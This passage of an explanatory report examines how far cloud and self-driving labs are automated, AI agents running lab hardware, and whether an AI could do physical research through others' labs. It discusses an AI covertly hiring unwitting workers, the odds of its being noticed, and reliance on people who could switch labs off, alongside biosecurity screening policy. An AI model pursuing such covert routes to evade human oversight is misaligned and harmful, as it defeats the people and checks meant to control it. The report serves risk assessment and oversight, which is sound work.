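For a protocol of 20 operations, this gives

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.99^{20} \approx 82\%.$$

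To cover 95 per cent of such protocols, the lab would have to automate about 99.7 per cent of operations. This $p$ counts every operation the lab has some automated way of doing, however often the machine fails. Failures during a run further reduce the share of protocols completed without human hands.

Groth and Cox found a similar drop. According to SoDA, the cloud labs offered more than half of a paper's methods for 56 per cent of the papers, but every method for only 3 per cent.

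Operations are not independent, though, so the share of protocols that robots can complete depends heavily on how the hard operations are distributed. If 100 protocols have 20 operations each and robots can do 95 per cent of the 2,000 operations, there are 100 they cannot do.

| Where the 100 hard operations fall | Protocols that robots can run completely |
|---|---|
| One in every protocol | 0 |
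| At random | About 36 |
| Four in each of 25 protocols | 75 |
| Twenty in each of 5 protocols | 95 |

Operations that are hard for robots often occur together in the same protocol. An experiment on mice requires somebody to hold, inject, observe and dissect the animals, while an experiment on purified DNA may need nothing harder than pipetting. This clustering raises the share of protocols that robots can run above the 36 per cent expected if hard operations occurred independently, because many of them fall in protocols that already contain another hard operation.

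Unpacking, loading and clearing away have the opposite effect because they occur in almost every protocol. A lab with no way to handle these steps is in the first row of the table, however capable its other machines are. A few operators increase coverage so much because even someone who only unpacks samples, loads machines and clears waste removes an obstacle from almost every protocol. A robot that could reliably do those chores might therefore increase unattended coverage more than a dozen new specialised instruments would.

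An average over all laboratories would hide most of the variation between them. A group that works only with DNA in plates may be able to automate nearly all its protocols, while a group that studies live animals may be unable to automate any, even if robots could do 95 per cent of the operations across the two groups.

### How much time do robots save?

The fraction of a protocol that is automated does not determine how much faster it runs. A lab may automate most of an experiment yet finish only a little sooner, because the remaining steps take as long as before. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this argument in 1967 about programs that can use several processors for only part of their work.

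Suppose a job takes time $T$, and a machine makes a fraction $f$ of it $s$ times faster. The untouched part still takes $(1-f)T$, and the faster part now takes $fT/s$. Dividing the old time by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{T}{(1-f)T + fT/s} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

If 80 per cent of the hours become 100 times faster, the result is

$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.008} \approx 4.8.$$

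If robots do eight hours of a ten-hour job 100 times faster than people, those eight hours shrink to about five minutes, but the other two hours remain. Making the robots 1,000 times faster than people would still leave the whole job just under 5 times faster, and 5 is the limit at any robot speed. If the robots instead took over one of the two remaining hours at 100-fold speed, the whole job would become about 9.2 times faster. Once robots do most of the work quickly, a lab gains more from automating the remaining manual steps than from buying faster robots.

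Gains in real labs are often smaller. *Integrating Scalable Genome Sequencing Into Microbiology Laboratories for Routine Antimicrobial Resistance Surveillance* reports that liquid handlers let labs process batches about two to three times as large in the same time. Amdahl's law would give the same result if pipetting had taken half to two thirds of the time and the robots had made it instantaneous. This interpretation is rough because the size of the other machines also limits batch size, but it shows how even a very fast liquid handler can produce a modest overall gain.

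The *E. coli* experiment gains far less because it consists mostly of waiting. If the handling takes three hours and the cells spend one hour recovering and two periods of 16 hours growing, the experiment takes 36 hours. Robots that did all the handling 100 times faster would cut this to just over 33 hours, a speed-up of 1.09 times.

Some of that waiting is unavoidable. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in good conditions. Growing one cell into a colony of 8 million takes 23 doublings, or nearly eight hours even if the cells never slow down. Human cells in a dish often need about a day to divide, so the same 23 doublings would take more than three weeks. A lab can get more results per week by growing many cultures at once, but the first result won't come any sooner.

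For many scientists, saving their own time matters more than finishing an experiment sooner. Holland and Davies point out that an automated protocol can be worthwhile without being faster if it requires less attention.

That saving depends on batch size. If an operator spends 45 minutes loading and clearing the machines whether the plate holds 8 samples or 96, the manual work comes to nearly six minutes per sample for 8 samples and 28 seconds for 96. Any figure for hours saved would therefore have to be given with the number of samples the lab ran.

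Large automated batches also carry a risk that hand-pipetting mostly avoids. Holland and Davies warn that a machine that dispenses the wrong amount will repeat the mistake across thousands of samples unless somebody or something detects it. Checking for such errors uses up some of the time the machine saved.

### How coverage differs between sciences

Within biomedicine, *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* describes genomics as one of the fields most ready for automation, and many sequencing facilities already use robots to prepare DNA. Drug screening is another long-established use of automation. Both involve handling large numbers of similar liquid samples in plates. At the other extreme, *Virtual Laboratories* (2025) puts social science outside the scope of robot scientists because its experiments are hard to automate.

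Coverage is probably much lower in animal research. Measuring body weight was among the ten most common methods missing from Groth and Cox's list, and it appeared in 8 to 21 per cent of the papers they examined, depending on the program. A scale in the floor of a cage can weigh a mouse, so their claim that nobody can automate this is too strong. Other tasks are a larger obstacle. Machines can supply food and water and film the animals' behaviour, but people usually do the injections, surgery and dissection, and welfare rules generally require somebody to check the animals every day. Emerald avoids these tasks by offering only work outside living animals. A project that ends with a test in mice will therefore have to run that test elsewhere, even if the cloud lab can run all its earlier protocols.

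In field work, a geologist's evidence includes a rock's position and surroundings, and sending the rock to a cloud lab loses much of that information unless somebody has recorded it. *AI for Science in Space* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for planetary missions, where reaching, touching or drilling a rock also changes what the instruments can measure afterwards. Instruments on Mars have already chosen, within limits, what to examine next. They work without human hands nearby because engineers spent years designing a small set of operations for one mission.

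Wang and colleagues also distinguish completing an action from obtaining valid evidence. A pump may run as commanded without anyone knowing how much liquid it delivered, and a spectrometer, which identifies materials from the light they give off or reflect, may return good data from the wrong target. Coverage figures on Earth call for the same caution, because a robot can complete all 20 operations of a protocol on the wrong sample and produce no usable result.

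Measurement is highly automated at X-ray beamlines, the stations at large facilities where scientists pass an intense X-ray beam through a sample. At many beamlines used to study protein structure, robots take frozen crystals from a storage tank and place them in the beam. The researcher can post the crystals and control the measurements from another country. But somebody first has to purify the protein, find conditions in which it will crystallise, and lift out crystals that may be less than a tenth of a millimetre across. Robots help set up the crystallisation trials, but people still tend to do much of the rest. The measurement may take minutes after weeks or months of preparation, so automating almost all of the beamline's operations can save only a small part of the project's total time.

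Commercial chip fabrication goes furthest. A silicon wafer may pass through more than 500 operations, so small gaps would be disastrous under the compounding formula. Even at 99 per cent coverage of operations, the chance of getting through 500 of them without needing a person would be

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.7\%.$$

At 99.99 per cent it would be about 95 per cent. Chip makers have good reason to automate the transfers between machines, because dust from people ruins chips and one factory may run the same process on many thousands of wafers. These identical discs travel between machines in sealed boxes, often on overhead tracks. People mostly maintain the equipment and deal with faults. A university cleanroom may have several of the same kinds of machine, but a student making a single experimental wafer usually carries it from one to the next by hand.

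## Could an AI pursue physical research through these labs?

An AI system that can plan experiments but has no body could do physical research through other people's laboratories if four things were true:

1. It can design experiments and write the orders for them.
2. The labs that take orders cover the work it needs.
3. Results come back fast enough to matter.
4. The labs keep running without people's cooperation.

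The first three premises are enough to show that an AI could pursue physical research with people's help. The fourth is needed only for the stronger conclusion that it could do so without help. Evidence for the first premise has improved quickly in the past year, but the fourth is still false of every lab described so far.

### Can an AI write the orders?

Coscientist wrote a valid order for Emerald's lab in 2023. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU-designed artificially intelligent coscientist automates scientific discovery*, Gabe Gomes planned to use Coscientist with the university's own cloud lab next. GPT-5 has since designed hundreds of plates for Ginkgo, and AutoDNA's software writes its own instrument code. In each case, engineers had first connected the software to particular machines.

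The Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a common way for AI agents to operate physical devices, is a newer project meant to shorten that preparation. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, developed MHS with Janelia, a biomedical research campus in Virginia, and opened a research preview on 27 August 2026.

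In Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview*, each device gets a driver, a small program that accepts simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". The user also describes the device in ordinary language, including facts usually kept in a paper manual or somebody's memory, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses this to produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent may adjust and which safety limits apply. The agent can then send commands one at a time or, for work that is too fast or too long for that, write a program that runs by itself.

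Laboratories already had a standard, SiLA, that lets instruments exchange commands. MHS differs mainly in that its device descriptions are meant for a language model to read.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon used MHS to connect a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and several cameras, spread across three computers with incompatible software. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* reports that this took eight hours, while such a set-up typically took weeks. Mint's *Anthropic’s new AI system lets lab machines talk to each other*, which relays a report in Nature, describes the reduction as from months to hours. Under the break-even rule, a saving that large makes automation worthwhile for far fewer runs.

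An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 then measured how a signal changed with concentration. *Model Hardware Standard*, the software company noze's summary of the partners' own accounts, reports that the top concentration on the first plate was too high for the plate reader, so the curve fitted badly. The agent discarded that plate, halved the top concentration, ran a fresh plate and accepted the result without human intervention. It had interpreted a result and chosen the next experiment, as a self-driving laboratory does, though the experiment was very simple.

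The Carnegie Mellon team also staged six faults, including a missing plate, a rotated plate and a disconnected camera. MHS blocked all six before any device moved. That is encouraging, but a system that caught only two thirds of such faults would still block all six about one time in eleven.

At the drug company Genentech, Claude tuned a liquid handler for a common protein measurement. It settled on flow rates of about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for a protein solution, which Genentech's automation experts thought reasonable. It also recovered from failures to pick up pipette tips. But when a bubble caused an error, Claude tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. After somebody explained the cause, it moved to a clean well and mixed less for the rest of the run.

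This is a small mistake, but it comes from a general weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude learns about the physical world through text and images, and that its spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. An error message about a bubble looks much like one about a software fault, where retrying is often the right response.

The most impressive pilot involved lasers rather than samples. QuEra builds quantum computers in which lasers control individual atoms, and each laser must hold an exact frequency. A knock or a change in temperature can push it off, and an expert then needs 5 to 10 minutes to bring it back. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how Claude worked overnight without a break, proposing a recovery method, testing it on a real laser, reading the instruments and revising the method. In the final test, the resulting program recovered the laser in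 695 of 700 trials, usually within seconds. It also dealt with all 43 times the laser jumped off frequency on its own during the pilot.

QuEra's staff had previously written a recovery program by hand, which according to Digital Trends worked 58 per cent of the time. QuEra says that program took two to three weeks, but Digital Trends and noze both say it took months, so it is unclear how much labour the agent saved. People still set the task and reviewed every step, and a laser specialist more than once stopped the agent from pursuing something that looked right but wasn't. According to noze, the agent could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware. The agent also paused before actions it judged even slightly risky, and some experiments waited all night for somebody to confirm them.

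A laser suits an AI agent unusually well. Electronics can adjust every relevant part, a failed attempt uses up no material, and the result appears almost at once. In a later task, Claude ran 363 experiments in 16 hours, or one every 2.6 minutes. All these figures come from Anthropic or its partners, and Anthropic had not published the standard by the end of August, so outsiders could not test it.

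An AI can therefore write orders for a good deal of routine work, and connecting it to the machines is getting cheaper. It is less able to work out what has gone wrong on the bench. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for letting agents control real labs partly because a scientist at an instrument may notice an unexpected clue and change course on the spot. A customer who gets only the data file, whether a person or a program, cannot do that.

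### Do the labs cover the work?

Robots alone can probably complete only a small share of ordinary protocols, but human operators raise that share a great deal. An AI that is free to choose its research question can keep to questions that the labs are equipped to study, much as graduate students pick thesis topics to suit the equipment they have. If the AI has one particular goal, a single missing operation can stop it.

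Protein design is a narrow topic that fits the available services well. A binder is a small protein that sticks to a chosen target, so it could be a starting point for a drug. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models designed binders for 15 targets and succeeded with 14. The designs were sequences of letters, which a customer can send by email. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and measured whether they bound. Adaptyv Bio describes its service as a simple interface that hides many reagents, instruments and checks.

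For this kind of project, the second premise is already true. The AI only needs a company that runs one standard protocol for every customer, as Plasmidsaurus does for plasmid sequencing, rather than a general-purpose cloud lab.

A binder is still far from being a medicine, though. Somebody has to test it in cells, then in animals and finally in patients, and each step is harder to order online than the last. A reader's comment under the essay *Heuristics for lab robotics, and where its future may go* suggests that the real obstacle in drug development is the cost of clinical trials, which laboratory robots do not reduce. That seems right for drugs, but it applies less to industrial enzymes or battery materials, which don't need testing in patients.

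### Are the results fast enough?

Research usually takes several rounds, because each result affects what to try next. If a project needs $R$ rounds, and each takes $t_d$ to design and $t_e$ to carry out, the total time is

$$T = R\,(t_d + t_e).$$

An AI can cut the design time, $t_d$, to almost nothing. Anthropic says that designing proteins with specialised software generally took experts days and often weeks, and that testing the designs still takes weeks. Twist Bioscience says in *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* that it tested 1,260 designs in less than three weeks.

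Suppose a team takes two weeks to design a batch of proteins and three weeks to have it tested, so it completes about 10 rounds a year. If an AI did the design in one day, the team could complete about 16. Even instant design would allow only 17, because testing would still take three weeks. In that time, the agent at QuEra could have run more than 11,000 experiments on its laser.

Whether that is fast enough depends on what the AI is competing with. Human scientists also wait three weeks for their proteins, so an AI that saves two weeks a round would work faster than they do. It can also run hundreds of projects at once, if somebody pays for them. But laboratory science probably won't speed up as much as programming has, because cell cultures can't be tested in seconds the way programs can.

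### Who keeps the labs running?

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee runs more than a dozen self-driving labs, a term it uses fairly loosely for labs in which AI makes at least one decision. In *Operations workforce powers ORNL's autonomous science future*, ORNL describes the people who build and maintain these labs. The chemist Craig Bridges listed the trades needed to open one of them, the Autonomous Chemistry Laboratory.

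| Trade | Work |
|---|---|
| Riggers | Moved the heavy robots and furnaces into place |
| Pipefitters | Connected up to eight gas supplies around the lab |
| Instrument technicians | Wired the equipment to the control computers |
| Sheet metal workers | Connected a large, custom ventilation enclosure |
| Carpenters | Built fixtures to hold equipment |
| Electricians | Supplied power, ran network cables to more than ten machines and installed a charging station for the mobile robot |

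Most of this work happens once, but a lab that runs all night also depends on ongoing work by people who never enter it. Utility, security and fire protection staff work around the clock at Oak Ridge, and the autonomous labs add to their work because they need steady power and constant network connections. Nearly 1,300 people work in facilities and operations for the whole campus, not only these labs.

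ORNL published the article to celebrate its operations staff, so it emphasises their work. It doesn't say how many hours of upkeep each lab needs or how long one could run without staff. Its list of trades is still useful because articles about self-driving labs rarely mention tradespeople such as pipefitters.

A rough sum shows why upkeep is hard to escape. A lab left alone stops when the first essential thing runs out, fills up or breaks:

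$$t_{\text{alone}} = \min(t_{\text{supplies}},\ t_{\text{waste}},\ t_{\text{fault}}).$$

Suppose a lab has enough pipette tips for six days and its waste container fills in four. It has ten essential machines, each of which breaks down about once in 100 days, so one of them fails every ten days on average. This lab will stop by day four. Doubling the machines' reliability would barely help until a person or robot could empty the waste.

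Engineers could enlarge the container, stock more tips, and have robots do some of the upkeep. Bai and colleagues' system printed and fitted its own vial holder, and a person steered the arm at Lawrence Livermore to wipe up a spill. But some enzymes spoil within weeks, gas cylinders run out, and the replacements come from other companies with their own workers. The fourth premise would have to hold for those suppliers too.

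Some of the work that keeps a lab running doesn't depend on anyone agreeing to a particular experiment. An electrician at Oak Ridge maintains the power supply whatever the chemists are making. An AI using the lab would benefit from that work without having to persuade the electrician, but would lose it as soon as the people in charge had a reason to switch the lab off.

### Can an AI hire hands?

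People without laboratories get experiments done every day by paying for them, so an AI without hands may be less limited than all of this suggests. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the most alarming version of this argument in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He argued that a system far more intelligent than people would need neither a body nor robots of its own, because with almost any connection to the outside world it could get physical work done through commercial services and people who didn't know whom they were working for. He presented this route as a minimum, because he thought a much more intelligent system would probably find a better one than a human writer could.

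An AI could plausibly hire people to do its physical work, since workers in many industries carry out tasks without knowing what they are for, and paying them is easy. But Yudkowsky's argument also requires the AI to have solved the scientific problem beforehand, so that it needs very few experiments and little manual work. If it needed many rounds of failed experiments, it would need many more people for much longer, and each failure would give somebody another occasion to ask what was going on.

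The ordinary route is to hire a contract research organisation, whose staff already know how to thaw cells, deal with foam and tell when a result looks wrong. The protein binder work followed this route, with Anthropic as the client. Some software now lets agents call on human labour as they would any other tool. *SAIL's Science Context Protocol helps AI agents communicate* describes a standard whose list of more than 1,600 tools can include software, robots, laboratory hardware and human technicians.

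Skilled staff can be expensive, so it matters whether an AI could rely on unskilled people given good advice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together model a kind of work that worries biosecurity specialists. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with safety filters off. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

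Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent).

Too few people finished for the trial to show much about the size of the effect. People with AI help could have been anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times as likely to finish as the others. Forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed, and Hong and colleagues had chosen the trial's size assuming even higher rates. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

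Other results in the trial slightly favour the language models. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of the AI group than the internet group reached the step. They also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

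A lack of manual skill doesn't quite explain the novices' difficulties. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. The AI group struggled more with a task that depended on correct design, where the models often gave wrong answers. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which suggests that people learn more from watching somebody do the work than from reading about it.

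The trial ended in August 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case for the newest systems. However, they gave participants a fully equipped lab and split the work into separate tasks, so finishing the core sequence was easier than doing a whole project alone.

The trial is also weak evidence about working with skilled staff, because it tested whether advice can turn a beginner into a competent technician. A contract research organisation's technicians are already trained, so an AI that hires them has to specify the right work, understand the results and answer questions. The protein binders and GPT-5's improvement of the cloning protocol are better evidence of whether an AI can do that, because experienced people did the bench work. Both projects went well,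 though each had a clear measure of success and a company that wanted it to work.

### Would better reasoning need fewer experiments?

An AI that hires people to run its experiments still has to wait for them to do the work and for cells to grow. A second reply is that a much better reasoner would need fewer experiments, so these delays would matter less. Yudkowsky argued for an extreme form of this in a 2008 essay, *That Alien Message*. He thought human scientists extract only a small part of the information in their data, and that a vastly better reasoner might guess at deep laws of physics from a few frames of video.

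Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a more moderate view in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He assumed that AI could run experiments by controlling robots or telling people what to do, but he thought intelligence would still face other limits. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, one experiment often has to finish before the next can begin, and sometimes the necessary data do not exist.

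Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) quotes Amodei's forecast that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. By Amdahl's law, this roughly tenfold speed-up is possible only if the waiting that nobody can shorten, skip or do in parallel makes up no more than a tenth of the time that progress takes now. Amodei expected AI to remove much of the waiting by finding better experiments and faster methods. He and Yudkowsky therefore agree that reasoning can replace some experiments, but disagree about how far it can replace them.

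A little arithmetic helps to show where the limit lies. Suppose there are $N$ possible explanations for something and each experiment has $k$ distinguishable results. After $n$ experiments there are at most $k^n$ different sets of results, so singling out any one explanation requires

$$k^n \ge N, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge \frac{\log N}{\log k}.$$

If one of 1,000 possible explanations is correct and each experiment gives a yes-or-no result, testing the explanations one at a time would take about 500 experiments on average. A perfect planner, who could always find an experiment that rules out half of the remaining explanations, would need 10. If careful reading of the literature first cut the list to 30, the planner would need five.

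Better reasoning therefore saves a great many experiments at first and far fewer later. It can replace experiments entirely only when existing knowledge leaves a single explanation, which sometimes happens. Some facts are also too local to deduce from physics, such as whether a particular vial is contaminated or an operator swapped two tubes. King points out that nature, unlike a business rival, does not try to deceive the scientist. However, a remote customer learns about nature through pumps, software and other people's notes, any of which may be wrong.

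AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is probably the best example on Yudkowsky's side. Its database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and finding one structure by experiment can take months. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

Claude's binders show a smaller saving. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, between 22 and 35 per cent of the designs bound to their targets, compared with the 10 to 15 per cent that Anthropic considers typical. If each design has an independent chance $p$ of working, the number needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success is

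$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

That gives 19 to 29 designs at the typical rate and 7 to 13 at Claude's. These figures are approximate because designs for the same target tend to fail together, but the saving in materials is considerable. Testing fewer designs saves almost no time, because a company can test either 7 or 29 in one batch. Better reasoning would save weeks only if it reduced the number of rounds.

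In the laser pilot, Claude needed hundreds of attempts to find a reliable recovery method, even though its training data presumably included most of the published physics of lasers. QuEra credits the pilot's success to trying far more cases than a human team would have had time for. So at least here, the AI did better than people by running more experiments, which was possible only because each one was quick and almost free. A much more capable system might need fewer, but there is little evidence yet that reasoning alone can replace slow experiments in biology.

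### How much help would the AI have?

An AI that works openly with a willing institution is in the easiest position, and such arrangements already exist. The institution supplies the money, the accounts and the legal responsibility, and its staff step in when the AI makes a mistake, such as misreading a bubble. Anthropic now has its own laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude entra in laboratorio*, the company divides its experimental work between that lab and outside partners. For an AI in this position, the lack of hands adds cost and delay to most projects but rules out few of them. Slow experiments and its own weakness at diagnosing physical faults would hold it back more.

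An AI that worked through unwitting people would lose much of this help. The Genentech experts could explain the bubbles because they knew what the experiment was for and could see the plate. Staff who don't know the purpose of a project can't tell which surprises matter, and a client who conceals it can't discuss them freely. The need for more people also raises the chance of discovery. If 20 people handle parts of a project and each has a 5 per cent chance of noticing something odd and reporting it, the chance that nobody does is

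$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%.$$

The 5 per cent figure is only an illustration. An operator who spends all day fitting columns may have almost no chance of noticing, while an experienced biologist may have a good one. Much therefore depends on the checks that labs and suppliers make before they accept an order. The pilots and trials above are poor evidence about this case, because everyone involved knew they were working with an AI.

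An AI with no human help would need the fourth premise to be fully true. It would have to unpack its own deliveries, empty the waste, repair its robots, including the ones that do the repairs, and keep the power supply and the factories that make its enzymes and pipette tips running. None of today's self-driving labs comes close. A lab that people had stocked beforehand might run for some days after they left, but even AutoDNA's longest run depended on people to restock it and clear its waste.

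## Who decides what a cloud laboratory will run?

The company or university that owns a cloud lab mostly decides what it will run. Governments restrict who may hold dangerous materials or send them abroad, and the United States has just tightened its rules on buying synthetic DNA. But no law in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union appears to require a cloud lab to find out what a customer's whole experiment is for.

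### Where a provider can refuse

A provider can first turn customers away when they open an account. They generally have to give personal details, a commercial or academic affiliation and a means of payment. In *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (2025), Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, who work with SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, consider it unclear how far a provider could verify an affiliation. At Emerald and Ginkgo, new customers also plan their first runs with the company's staff, who presumably learn much more about the project than they would from a form.

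The lab can also refuse a parcel, or ask what a sample contains and where it came from. It can then review the protocol before running it. At a National Academies workshop in Washington in April 2024, Emerald's co-founder D.J. Kleinbaum said that the company vets both users and experiments to make sure the work is physically feasible, safe and free of biosecurity concerns (*Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology*, 2024). Emerald does not appear to have published its criteria or the number of orders it refuses.

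Finally, the operators and engineers on the laboratory floor may notice something odd once the work has begun.

| Point | Legal duties | Voluntary checks and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Sanctions and export law rule out some customers | Most checks on identity and purpose are voluntary |
| Accepting samples and reagents | Rules on listed pathogens, toxins and chemicals; export licences for some parcels | Labs can ask about the origin of anything else |
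| Reviewing the protocol | Safety rules for some kinds of work | Some labs review for misuse; several people have proposed common standards or software for it |
| Observation by staff | Apparently no specific duty to look for misuse | Labs can train staff and give them somewhere to report |

### What the law covers

Most of the legal duties depend on the material a lab handles, whatever the experiment. In the United States, a lab must register with the government before holding certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and in Britain it must notify the government. Britain and the EU also require a risk assessment for laboratory work with genetically modified microbes. This is probably the closest current law comes to requiring a review of a whole experiment, but the assessment covers accidental harm to people and the environment, so a customer's intentions have little bearing on it.

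The newest American rules are in the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026. It replaced the 2024 framework that had treated cloud labs as customers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The same rule covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own lab. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more genetic letters, verify their customers, report orders that raise concern and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

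A university cloud lab that depends on federal life-science grants would presumably have to follow these rules when it buys DNA, but a private lab with private customers would not. A university that breaks the rules could lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

Congress could extend the duty to private buyers. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bipartisan bill, would require every seller of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers, except for clearly harmless material. Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI signed a letter in June asking Congress for mandatory screening, as did DNA companies including Twist Bioscience. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity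 to the Honor System* why a firm might want regulation. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the business.

A separate White House policy from July 2026 covers high-risk life-science research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, as writing that researchers, institutions and funders "will be held accountable" for evaluating and reporting on such work. The policy comes closer to judging whole experiments, but it places that responsibility on the customer's side. Bhattacharya's list seems to leave out commercial cloud lab providers, though a university that runs a cloud lab might count as an institution.

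Britain has had voluntary screening guidance for buyers and sellers of synthetic DNA since October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes both as parallel to the American initiative and suggests that foreign suppliers may screen anyway to keep their access to the US market. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that many suppliers elsewhere have no explicit duty to screen, particularly in poorer countries. Neither the British guidance nor the European proposal appears to require cloud labs to review their customers' protocols.

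### Export controls

Export law can cover more of an experiment, because it can apply to data and advice as well as goods. The EU and 42 countries, including Britain and the United States, coordinate their controls on chemical and biological items through an informal body called the Australia Group. Brockmann and colleagues examined each step of a cloud-lab order to see where the customer or provider might need a licence if the two were in different countries.

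| What crosses the border | Does it need an export licence? |
|---|---|
| A sample on its way to the lab, or a product on its way back | Yes, if it is on a control list, or if the sender knows it may be meant for a weapons programme |
| The customer's code for the experiment | Possibly, but it is unlikely to qualify as controlled technology |
| Access to the lab's software over the internet | Only if the software is controlled, and countries disagree on whether access counts as an export |
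| Results | Possibly, though an exemption for basic research may often apply |
| Advice from the lab's staff on designing the experiment | Possibly, as technical assistance |

Export controls therefore work much better for physical goods than for data. They also generally do not apply to a customer in the same country as the lab. Brockmann and colleagues conclude that export controls can provide only limited oversight of cloud labs, though a provider still needs to know which of its services might require a licence.

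### Why DNA screening does not assess an experiment

A DNA supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, investigates the customer if there is a match, and decides whether to fill the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says the goal "is not to review every biology experiment".

The supplier doesn't see what the lab will add to the DNA, which cells will receive it or what the customer plans to measure. Many experiments use no newly made DNA, and a chemistry order may involve no biology. The supplier may also mistake harmless work for dangerous work. A sequence from a virus may look alarming on its own when the customer needs it to check a diagnostic test, like the one for swine fever that AutoDNA ran. Somebody who could read the whole protocol would be more likely to see that the work was harmless.

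A cloud lab has a complete protocol for each experiment before it starts, because customers must specify every operation. This ought to make the lab easier to oversee than an ordinary one, where much of the procedure is in a notebook or in somebody's head.

*Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) is a small demonstration of the idea, built at a hackathon. The program converts protocols in several formats, including Emerald's, into one common form. It then maps how the steps connect and applies rules that a lab can adjust, covering misuse as well as ordinary matters such as hazardous waste and shipping. Gault built it because oversight becomes harder when reviewers look at single reagents or steps. It is a proof of concept by one independent researcher, so it provides little evidence of how accurate such screening would be on real orders.

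Accuracy will probably be the main difficulty. Brockmann and colleagues think that, apart from listed materials, a provider has few warning signs to go by. Dangerous orders would also be extremely rare, which makes even a good test produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a lab receives 10,000 orders a year and one of them is dangerous. If the software flags 99 per cent of dangerous orders and 1 per cent of harmless ones, the chance that a flagged order is dangerous is

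$$\frac{0.99 \times 1}{0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 9{,}999} \approx 1\%.$$

The lab would have about 100 harmless orders to clear each year, or two a week, which one trained scientist could manage easily. If the software flagged 10 per cent of harmless orders, there would be 19 a week to clear, so the lab would need more reviewers and its customers would start to complain about delays. The software could therefore sort orders, but a lab that let it refuse them without human review would turn away much legitimate work.

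### Proposals for common standards

At present each provider sets its own checks. In November 2024 two RAND researchers, Lee and Del Castello, made a shared standard the main recommendation of their commentary *Robust biosecurity measures should be standardized at scientific cloud labs*. With such a standard, a customer would face similar checks at every lab, and a careful lab would lose less business to a careless one.

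The DNA industry offers a precedent. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agree to screen sequences and customers. Members now account for up to 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene-synthesis capacity, and one major cloud-lab provider has joined. But membership is only a modest guarantee. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that companies had to demonstrate their screening to join but were not tested again. The IGSC protocol also covers only DNA orders, so a cloud lab could follow it fully and still have no policy on which experiments it will run.

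Participants in the National Academies workshop made several suggestions, which were individual views and not joint recommendations. Tessa Alexanian, then at a biosecurity organisation called IBBIS, proposed five lines of work:

1. Find ways to identify automated and computer-run experiments of concern.
2. Monitor how far AI lowers the knowledge that someone would need to cause harm.
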